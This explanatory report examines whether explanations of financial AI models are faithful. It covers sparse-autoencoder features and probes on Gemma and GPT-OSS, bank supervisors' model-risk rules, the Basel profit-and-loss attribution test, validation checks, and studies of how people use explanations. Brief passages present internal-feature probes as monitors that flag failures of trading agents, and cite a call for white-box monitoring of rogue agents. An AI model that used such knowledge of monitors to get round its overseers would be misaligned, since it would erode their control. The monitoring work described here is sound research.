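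A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network. It converts the hidden numbers x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct x:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x′ = W₂h

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the values of W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of h, which favours keeping few of them active. Each entry is an internal feature, a pattern in the model's own numbers rather than an input such as volatility. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, h had 16,384 entries. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses the same technique on a larger Gemma model.

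Internal features are initially identified only by number. A larger language model can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Tatsat and Shater also increased the activation of one feature at a time while Gemma completed a sentence about the meaning of the word "X". When they increased feature 471, Gemma wrote about credit and financial risk. Both methods produce labels written by a language model, so the labels need testing like any other reason a model writes. For instance, the paper lists feature 2691 as finance-related, but its description is mostly about giving or producing something, such as information or entertainment.

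Researchers test a feature's effect by adding Δh to it and running the rest of the model on W₂(h + Δh) instead of its usual activations. Tatsat and Shater raised feature 471 while Gemma sorted statements about companies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The number of "very positive" statements it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953.

This shows that changing the feature can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature represents credit risk. Nearly all of the gain came from statements that Gemma had previously classified as "somewhat positive". Errors on neutral statements, which it had also placed in that class, fell from 132 to 36. Raising the feature may simply have made the answer "somewhat positive" less likely. The paper reports no comparison with raising an unrelated feature by a similar amount. The experiment also doesn't show that Gemma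 normally relies on feature 471. In the addition experiment from *Parasite Features*, a variable could control a model's answers even though the model hardly needed it.

In a later paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied agents, which are language models that can use outside tools, for example to fetch market data or place a trade. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether each step required a tool, using the model's internal features from just before that step. The probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 51% of the time.

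The researchers then set the most important features to zero. Removing ten features changed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it in 1 of 10 for Gemma. But they removed the features only from the probe's input, which did not change the agent's own calculation. They acknowledge that the test shows what the probe relies on and does not establish what causes the agent to act. To test the cause, they would have to change the features while the agent generates its answer, much as an interchange test swaps a gate's weights.

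The probe could still be a useful alarm, since it flagged about three quarters of the cases in which GPT-OSS failed to use a tool it needed. Probes that read the raw hidden numbers were more accurate on similar data, but they do not show which internal features set off a warning. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents the work as a method for monitoring AI, and the evidence supports that description better than a claim that it explains decisions.

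The method also requires access to the model's hidden layers. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* points out that companies cannot inspect these layers in closed models, which they use through a provider. A fund that trades with a closed model can still change the facts in its prompts and see whether the decisions change in line with the stated reasons.

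## What financial supervisors require

Financial supervisors write much more about how a bank should manage its models than about how it should explain them. In their main texts, they expect independent experts to examine any important model, and some laws give customers a right to reasons for decisions. None of these texts sets a minimum standard for how faithfully a regime label or a list of feature shares must describe a neural network.

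### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model's output. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is numbered SR 26-2 and replaces SR 11-7, the guidance in place since 2011.

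The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A network that forecasts returns or loan defaults fits this definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that don't apply such theories do not. A bank might therefore argue that a regime label based on a fixed volatility cut-off is not a model, even if a model depends on it.

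How closely a bank should check a model depends on how complex it is, how much business relies on its output and what the bank uses it for. The agencies divide the checks into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's tests. In a regime model, the design choices include the number of regimes and the gate's input features. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models.

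That is the guidance's only mention of interpretability. It does not define the term or require a measure to be faithful, and it offers benchmarking as an alternative. Ye's volatility network, for example, would do well in a benchmark even though its gate hardly needed the regime variables. A bank that only benchmarked such a network would have evidence of the network's accuracy but not for its regime explanation.

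Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, for instance through backtesting. If the errors stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model. This tests the forecasts, so a model with meaningless regime labels can pass. However, the agencies also recommend outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on that judgement. Naming a regime is an expert judgement, so a bank could test its regime names this way.

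Monitoring continues once the model is in use, because clients, products and markets change. A bank that watches only the model's inputs and labels could miss the kind of failure Sanderink studied, in which the inputs look normal but their relationship with returns has changed. Monitoring therefore has to include outcomes, which can take months to arrive for a long-term forecast and years for a loan.

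The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Without that standing, a validator could show that a feature share depends entirely on the chosen baseline, and the trading desk could keep reporting the share anyway.

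Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation, but it should tell the people involved about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

### How far the guidance binds banks

The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". The OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule defining the latter term on 27 August 2026. According to the OCC (2026), the rule also revises how supervisors issue "matters requiring attention", formal notices of problems that a bank has to fix. A bank therefore needs both the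 rule and the model guidance to judge when weak validation could lead to supervisory action.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, but a bank's general risk management still has to cover such systems. The guidance can therefore apply to only part of a product. For example, it covers a neural network that forecasts volatility but not a language model that reads the forecast and picks a trading strategy.

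The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Supervisors began examining that use without waiting for a new standard. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group of state supervisors had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are smaller than the banks the federal guidance is aimed at.

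On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title refers to the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, not only to systems that exceed human ability. The OCC keeps the April principles for AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and describes the new framework as more applicable to the systems that the April guidance left out.

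The OCC's framework links the strength of a bank's controls to the harm that a failure could cause. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, lists explainability as only one of nine factors that a bank could use to classify risk, alongside others such as autonomy and whether a decision can be reversed. According to the summary, the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners can use the framework to ask about a language model's stated reasons for a loan decision, but it does not specify how accurate those reasons must be.

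### A proposal to trade explanation for performance

The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors worldwide. It reviews several countries' rules on models and proposes changes. The proposals are the researchers' own and are not binding.

The paper lists five limitations of the methods that banks use to explain complex models:

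| Limitation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match the model's actual decision |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a wider population or data set |
| No ground truth | There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete |
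| Misleading interpretation | A wrong explanation looks plausible |

The lack of an agreed measure does not prevent testing, but without one supervisors can hardly write a pass mark into a rule.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on how the model is used and who the explanation is for. They also point out that existing rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings stricter requirements.

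In one of the paper's examples of explanations for customers, from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, a driver is told that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages are feature shares, like "momentum 45%", and depend on a baseline that the example omits.

In another example, the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. This counterfactual explanation is easier to check, because the bank can lower the debt by 15% in the application and run the model again. It is specific about what the model does, but it may leave out other changes that would also have led to approval.

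The paper's main proposal is a trade between explanation and performance. As a first step, a bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing them in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then go further and grant a waiver to a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would accept safeguards, such as:

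- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay consistent, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring and more human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions
- for high-impact uses, a plan for quickly withdrawing the model if it performs badly

Showing that a model is clearly better is difficult. A credit model developed in good years may beat a simple one on every available test and then fail in the next recession. Past data usually contain few recessions. Comparing the models under substantially different inputs, as the paper suggests, helps to reveal odd behaviour, but it cannot show which model's forecasts would be accurate in conditions that have not yet occurred. The safeguards would limit the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, but they do not include a check that the partial explanation is faithful.

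For models that calculate regulatory capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest allowing complex AI only for some types of risk and exposure, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount that the standard formulas produce, once the floor is fully in force.

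If the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of the $4.8 billion its models imply. A stricter floor of 85% would raise this to $6.8 billion.

The floor works whether or not anyone can explain the model, so it probably protects depositors better than a chart of feature shares would. It does not help if the standard formulas also underestimate the risk, and a bank whose model ranks borrowers badly can still lend to the wrong people.

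### Who must receive an explanation

Bank supervisors elsewhere differ on whom they expect a bank to explain its models to. Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, has published a guideline on model risk that takes effect on 1 May 2027. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The ECB has a guide for euro area banks that use such models.

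Other texts protect the people affected by a decision. They include the EU's AI Act and data-protection law, Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), and Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

| Text | Who should receive an explanation | What it provides for checking faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| US model guidance | No specified audience, though validators and users need to understand the model's limits | Optional interpretability measures |
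| Canada, E-23 | Depends on the model's purpose, autonomy and impact | Independent review of soundness and performance |
| UK, SS1/23 | Model users and other stakeholders | Independent validation, without a specific test |
| ECB guide | Each group of stakeholders | Yearly assessment of the explanation tools |
| EU AI Act | The lender that uses the system and the affected applicant | No specific test |
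| Singapore, FEAT | Customers who ask | No specific test |
| US Regulation B | Applicants refused credit | Reasons must be accurate, but no specific test |

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covers all federally regulated banks and insurers in Canada, with requirements that grow with the risk. Its definition of a model includes AI and, unlike the US guidance, makes no exception for generative systems. The owner of a proposed AI model should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a "black box" needs other controls. OSFI also treats good data as part of explainability, since nobody can properly explain an output without knowing where the inputs came from. After firms asked for more direction during the consultation, OSFI added guidance on explainability for the different stages of a model's life, but its standards for model development still let each institution set its own explainability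 requirements.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA describes explainability as how far people can understand how a model works in non-technical terms. The PRA also counts a lack of explainability as one source of a model's complexity, so a bank should therefore give an opaque network closer attention. However, the PRA's description concerns understanding, and people can understand a false explanation.

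Supervisors also disagree about models from outside suppliers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and does not allow a firm to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Many firms would struggle to meet that standard. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it included third-party models.

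### The ECB's demands on explanation tools

The ECB comes closest to asking for a test of the explanations themselves. It first published expectations for machine learning in internal models in July 2025 and kept them when it updated its guide in June 2026, according to a consultancy's summary, Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026).

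Under the guide, a bank has to justify a model's complexity and give each group of stakeholders an explanation suited to that group. If an explanation tool is itself a model, as LIME would be, the bank has to document the tool's limitations. The bank also has to assess its explanation tools at least once a year.

Validators also have to examine the effect of randomness in training. The bank should record details such as random seeds and the order of the data so that others can reproduce the model. This only partly addresses the unstable explanations that Kumar and colleagues found. Retraining a network from its recorded seed should reproduce its explanation, but the validator still needs to train it with other seeds to learn how much the explanation depends on chance.

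The guide concerns models that calculate required capital, so it does not cover a network that only picks shares for a fund. The bank also chooses the test for a yearly assessment of an explanation tool, and it could choose an uninformative one, such as checking that the tool's SHAP values add up to the forecast.

Capital rules can favour a plausible estimate over a more accurate one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Dutch report on the requirement that estimates in credit-risk models be "plausible and intuitive". AI can produce unintuitive but more accurate estimates, which might fail this requirement.

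### Customers' rights in the EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. This category does not include models that calculate banks' capital. The developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. A person harmed by a decision based on the system can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

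These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check which date now applies.

Applicants also have rights under the EU's data-protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

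The ruling comes close to requiring faithful explanations, because an explanation that described principles the model did not apply would fail it. The court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which a tester can check by changing the data. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. At least one outsider could therefore compare the explanation with the system.

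The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its non-binding FEAT principles in 2018. They recommend that customers be able to ask which data affected an AI-driven decision and how, and to appeal the decision. In November 2025, MAS proposed more detailed guidelines on managing AI risks for all kinds of financial institutions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that MAS has observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI.

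### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

Under Regulation B, a US lender must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the rejection, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is a legal requirement for faithfulness, although nobody has to run a particular test to show that a lender has met it. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

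The commentary describes two ways of finding the principal reasons from a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These are two baselines, and they can produce different answers:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 points | 30 points |
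| Average of those who just passed | 30 points | 35 points |
| Average of all applicants | 32 points | 50 points |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 10 points on income and 5 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 12 on income and 20 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Both answers describe the scorecard accurately, but the first is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

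A neural network has no separate points for income and credit history, so a lender first has to choose an attribution method. The commentary allows methods other than the two it describes if their results are substantially similar. This is easy to check for a scorecard, but for a network with strong interactions between inputs, it is unclear which results to compare against.

In April 2026, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance, according to its bulletin. Applicants keep their rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, but examiners and banks now have less official advice on how to apply those rights to a scoring model.

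### Funds and trading firms

The banking texts do not apply to hedge funds, asset managers and independent trading firms unless they belong to a banking group. The rules that do apply to them mostly concern honest statements and orderly trading.

In the US, investment advisers have a duty to act in their clients' interest. The marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits registered advisers from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it if the SEC asks. An adviser who advertises that its network "explains every trade" therefore needs evidence. In March 2024, two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle SEC charges of making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Those cases concerned whether the firms used AI as they claimed, but an unsupported claim of interpretability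 could raise the same kind of problem.

The SEC requires US brokers that give clients access to markets to have controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or look like errors. EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and review their systems every year. Their compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A firm could meet these requirements without knowing which features drove a particular forecast. Investors who want that information usually have to ask for it before putting money in a fund.

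### The Basel profit-and-loss attribution test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, requires a quantitative test called profit-and-loss attribution for each trading desk whose market-risk capital a bank wants to calculate with its own model. The test compares two calculations of the desk's daily profit or loss and, despite its name, does not divide profits among features.

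The first calculation revalues the positions held at the end of the previous day at today's market prices, using the bank's main pricing systems. The second revalues the same positions with the risk model, using only the risk factors in that model. Risk models simplify, for example by using one interest rate for several similar bonds. If the missing detail matters to the desk, the two results diverge. Both calculations leave out fees and trades made during the day.

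The bank compares about a year of results, or 250 trading days, using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures whether the two series put the days in the same order from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how much their distributions differ:

KS = maxₓ | F₁(x) − F₂(x) |

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the fractions of days on which each calculation gives a result of x or less. The thresholds are:

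| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk can use the model |
| Amber | all other results | all other results | The desk can use the model, with extra capital |
| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standard formulas |

Over 250 days, a KS statistic below 0.09 means the two profit series being compared differ by no more than 22 in their number of days at or below any given profit. A desk must also pass a separate backtest to use the model. Countries have introduced the new market-risk rules at different times, and the ECB guide covers both the old and the new EU rules during the transition, according to Management Solutions.

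The two statistics detect different errors. If the risk model always reports half of the true gain or loss, it still ranks the days correctly, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But for normally distributed results, the KS statistic would be about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If a model reports the correct set of results but on the wrong days, the distributions match and the KS statistic is 0, but the correlation would be close to zero.

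The test provides little information about a neural network that chooses the desk's trades. Both calculations start from positions the desk already holds, so the result does not depend on why the network chose them. If the bank uses a network inside the risk model to value positions, the test checks that network's output but not any explanation of it.

A green result does not prove that the risk model contains the right factors. Suppose a desk's results depend on one share price, but the model uses a different share price whose returns are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the first. If both sets of returns are normally distributed, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.89 and the KS statistic would usually be low enough to pass. The model would do well on the test until the two prices stopped moving together.

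The idea behind the test could still be useful for explanations, because a tester could rebuild a model's forecasts from its explanation alone and compare them with the real ones. In the toy model with m = 1 and volatility spread evenly from 0 to 1, a reader who knows only the label would forecast 1.25 on calm days and −0.25 on crisis days. These forecasts have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87 with the real ones, which would fall in the green zone. But the KS statistic is 0.25, more than twice the red threshold, because the reader makes only two different forecasts, while the model produces every value from −1 to 2. The Basel Committee chose its thresholds for trading desks, so a bank using such a test for explanations would have to set and justify its own.

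## How risk teams and investors check the claim

Before relying on a claim of interpretability, a risk team or investor needs someone other than the developer to test it. Most published guidance on such reviews comes from banking. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, draw on more than a decade of validation under SR 11-7, the earlier US guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), MAS describes how banks in Singapore control their models. Both concentrate on performance, but a reviewer can add a check of the explanation at each step:

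| Step | Usual check, mostly of performance | Added check of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | Minimum accuracy | Stated effect of the label, stated baseline for the shares |
| Rebuild from records | Same forecasts | Same labels and shares, then tests of faithfulness |
| Challenger model | Accuracy against other models | Accuracy against the same network without its regime mechanism |
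| Extreme inputs | Size of the errors | Whether the explanation still predicts how the forecast changes |
| Limits and triggers | Accuracy and changes in the inputs | Failed spot checks of labels and shares |
| Refit | Accuracy on recent data | All the explanation tests again |

### Fixing the claim and the pass marks

At most of the banks in the MAS review, developers and validators agree on thresholds for acceptable performance. Agreeing on them before the tests prevents a developer from choosing a threshold that the model has already met.

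A claim about an explanation needs the same precision. "The model turns defensive in a crisis" is too vague to test. A testable version for the toy model is that inserting a crisis day's volatility into a calm day with a rising price makes the forecast negative at least 95% of the time. This claim would fail, because the forecast turns negative only when v exceeds 2/3. If v is spread evenly, only two thirds of the days labeled "crisis" meet that condition.

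The reviewer also has to decide how many cases to test. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives a useful formula for this. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. Twelve successful tests leave room for a failure rate of 22%, and getting the limit down to 1% takes 299. Ten slightly different versions of the same trade are not ten independent tests.

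Banks usually check whether an explanation is plausible. According to the MAS review, developers find the most important features with a method such as SHAP and assess whether they are "intuitive from a business and/or user perspective". Developers must provide extra justification for features that aren't. This gives them a reason to prefer whichever attribution method produces the more sensible-looking list.

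### Rebuilding the explanation

The reviewer then tries to reproduce the forecasts, labels and shares from saved records. Most of the banks require developers to document the data, code, software versions, settings and random seeds. The reviewer also needs the explanation method's settings, including its baseline, to reproduce the shares.

Checks need to compare numbers as well as decisions. Ahmadi Achachlouei planted errors in an artificial credit scorecard. One error put borrowers using exactly 80% of their credit into the wrong group, which lowered their estimated probability of default by 4.6 percentage points and raised their score by 11.5 points. The scorecard still rejected them, so a comparison of decisions would have missed the error. A grid of 40 test inputs, some exactly on the boundaries between groups, exposed it.

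The tests can be faulty too. In an earlier version of this test suite, a comparison program never ran the model it was supposed to check, so every comparison passed. That version still passed all 41 of its own checks. A reviewer can guard against this by planting a known error, such as swapping the shares of two features, and confirming that the review catches it.

A successful rebuild shows that the records are complete, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true, because a false one can be reproduced just as easily. The reviewer still has to test the label and the shares on the rebuilt model by swapping regime states and changing features.

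### Challengers and extreme inputs

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model's performance with that of simpler and more complex models, and they expect any added complexity to bring a demonstrable improvement. To test a regime explanation, the challenger should instead be the same network without the claimed mechanism, for example one whose gate always gives the experts equal weight. If this challenger forecasts equally well, the regime mechanism does not improve forecasts overall, though it may still affect individual ones.

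They also advise retraining the model with different random seeds and data samples, and checking that performance stays similar. Kumar and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy can have very different explanations, so the reviewer should also set a limit on how far the labels and shares may move. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that SHAP and LIME are approximations and may not explain a model accurately, but their tests of a model's outcomes do not include one that would detect an inaccurate explanation.

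Banks test models on extreme inputs, outside the range used in training. The toy model shows why the explanation needs this test too. Its volatility scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest past level. If a crash pushes v to 1.2 and nobody has capped the scale, the gate gives the reversal expert a weight of 120% and the trend expert −20%. The forecast for m = 1 is then −1.6, which is more negative than either expert's own forecast. A report of "crisis, 120%" would be accurate, but few readers would know how to interpret it.

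Combinations of inputs also have to stay realistic. The reviewer can start with the worst days on record and change one group of related features at a time.

### Triggers and refits

Once the model is in use, banks monitor it against set limits. Some banks in the MAS review have an early-warning threshold and separate thresholds for retraining and for rebuilding the model. A few have kill switches for their most critical systems, such as those used in trading.

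Sudjianto and Zhang suggest triggering a review when the distribution of an important feature moves too far from its past distribution. They treat two measures of this distance, the population stability index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the same thing. They are different. With pᵢ as the past proportion of days in group i and qᵢ as the recent one, the usual formula for the index is

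PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If the share of calm days falls from 80% to 60%, the population stability index (PSI) is about 0.20, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.02. A trigger of 0.1 would therefore start a review if the team uses the PSI, but not if it uses the divergence.

Neither measure can detect a change in how the features relate to returns, and neither tests the explanation. To test the explanation, the risk team can recalculate the shares for a random sample of recent forecasts, change the top feature in each by a realistic amount, and count how often the forecast moves as the report implied. A rise in failures would be a reason to stop publishing the explanation, even if the forecasts were still good.

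The largest gap in banking practice is in checking explanations after a model is retrained. The MAS review distinguishes major changes, such as a new network design, from retraining on recent data, which "may only require checks on AI performance". But retraining can change which expert handles turbulent markets, which state number means "crisis" and which of two correlated features the network uses, all without affecting accuracy. Test results for an explanation therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Some banks let certain models retrain automatically, with stricter monitoring of data and performance.

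These checks also vary in independence. One bank in the review required independent validation for all its AI. Most others required it only for higher-risk systems and had colleagues of the developers review the rest.

### Asking about one past trade

Investors in a fund seldom get to run such a review, but they can question the manager. *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain*, a CFA Institute blog post from August 2026, suggests that investors name a trade from the last quarter and ask which signals caused it and why the model made that decision. The post's author has put this question to many managers.

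The post grades the answers on three levels. In a strong answer, the manager reconstructs the decision from named signals and connects them to economic logic. In a standard answer, the manager identifies the signals but struggles to explain why they should have had that effect. In a concerning answer, the manager cannot reconstruct the decision and points to overall performance instead. Even an accurate general description of the research process does not answer the question, because it would be the same for every trade.

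Naming the trade is a good idea because it stops the manager from preparing one flattering example. It also reveals a serious record-keeping problem if the manager cannot find out what the model did on a given day. The grading is weaker because it reserves the top grade for answers that make economic sense, even though, according to the post, SHAP values can be plausible without being faithful. A manager who says "momentum was strong and the market was calm" may get that grade without having looked at the model, while one who honestly reports that the trade came from an odd interaction between two features would get a lower grade for a more faithful answer.

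Saved evidence would make a fluent story much harder to pass off as a reconstruction. For each trade, the manager would need to keep:

- the input data as they stood at the time, without later revisions
- the exact version of the model and code
- the forecast, gate weights and feature shares produced that day
- the existing portfolio, and the limits and cost estimates that turned the forecast into an order

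The manager can compute a hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and send it to the fund's administrator on the day of the trade. The hash can show that the files have not changed since, but it does not prove that they produced the trade. To check this, the investor watches the manager rerun the model and compares the resulting order with the broker's record.

The investor can then ask the manager to predict how the model would respond to different inputs. If the manager says the model bought because the trend was positive, the investor asks what it would have done with the same trend and higher volatility. The manager has to write down the answer before rerunning the model, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The manager can do the rerun on their own computer, without handing over the code.

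### From a forecast to a trade

The portfolio and its limits belong in those records because a trade depends on more than the forecast. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to test a whole trading system for this reason. The system traded eight randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks. A neural network used past prices and 13 features of tweets about each company to forecast the change between the day's opening and closing prices. Each forecast was a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. Under the trading rule, the system bought a stock at the open if the forecast was above a threshold and sold it at the close.

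The researchers looked for small changes in the inputs that would move the forecast the most. They calculated the gradient of an output, such as the forecast mean, with respect to every input, nudged the input with the largest gradient, and repeated. They rejected any change that took a feature outside its historical range.

Deza and colleagues moved the distribution in six ways for the software company Autodesk and the car-parts maker BorgWarner, and reported three measures of forecast error each time. The errors grew in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but returns across four trading strategies rose in 23 of 48 comparisons, fell in 20 and did not change in 5. When they increased the spread of BorgWarner's forecasts, for example, all three errors grew, but the return of the simplest strategy rose from 4.3% to 8.7%.

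If a trading rule buys whenever the forecast is positive, lowering the forecast from 4% to 2% doesn't change the trade. And if a worse forecast happens to cancel a trade that would have lost money, the return goes up.

Even the return per trade can mislead. When the researchers raised the mean forecast for Charter Communications, the stricter of two trading rules produced trades on 26.3% of days instead of 7.4%, and its average return per trade fell from 0.73% to 0.27%. With about 3.6 times as many trades, the total return should have risen by roughly 30% before trading costs, but the researchers describe it as falling to a third.

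The numbers deserve little weight because the test covered only about a hundred trading days and the network was badly overfitted. The simplest strategy gained 6,148% on Autodesk in the training data but lost 11.3% in the test. A combination of features can also be unrealistic even when each feature stays within its own range. The general point still holds because it follows from the trading rule, and it applies to feature shares as well. In the toy model with m = 1, raising v from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2, but the rule still buys. Raising v to 0.7 cancels the purchase. An investor cannot tell from a feature's share of the forecast which of these changes matters for the trade.

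Later work, such as the attribution of the Sharpe ratio in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, added a way to trace features through to portfolio performance. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) extends the argument to financial systems built on language models. It holds that validation should cover the full application, including its data, tools, safeguards and governance, and that a model's benchmark scores are useful mainly for initial screening.

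### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation is of little use to a portfolio manager if it doesn't help them predict what the model will do or notice its mistakes. Researchers test whether an explanation helps with prediction through forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* The participants saw charts of artificial time series with part of each line highlighted, and guessed whether a simulated AI had put the series in class A or class B. They did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 rounds without it. Depending on the group, the highlights had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the part of the line that decided the class. The task was not financial, but it resembles reading a price chart with marked days,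 and participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even fully correct highlights helped only some participants predict well above chance. Small improvements in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to the people who read the report.

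The study also found that participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated. If it holds, it is a problem for risk committees, because a manager's sense of understanding the model would be least informative when the explanation is faulty, which the manager usually has no way of knowing. Some participants also predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

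In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw only its prediction, and others also got one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations, the kind closest to "momentum 45%", did not make decisions more accurate than the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy overall, although people found them harder to understand. High stated confidence made people follow the AI more.

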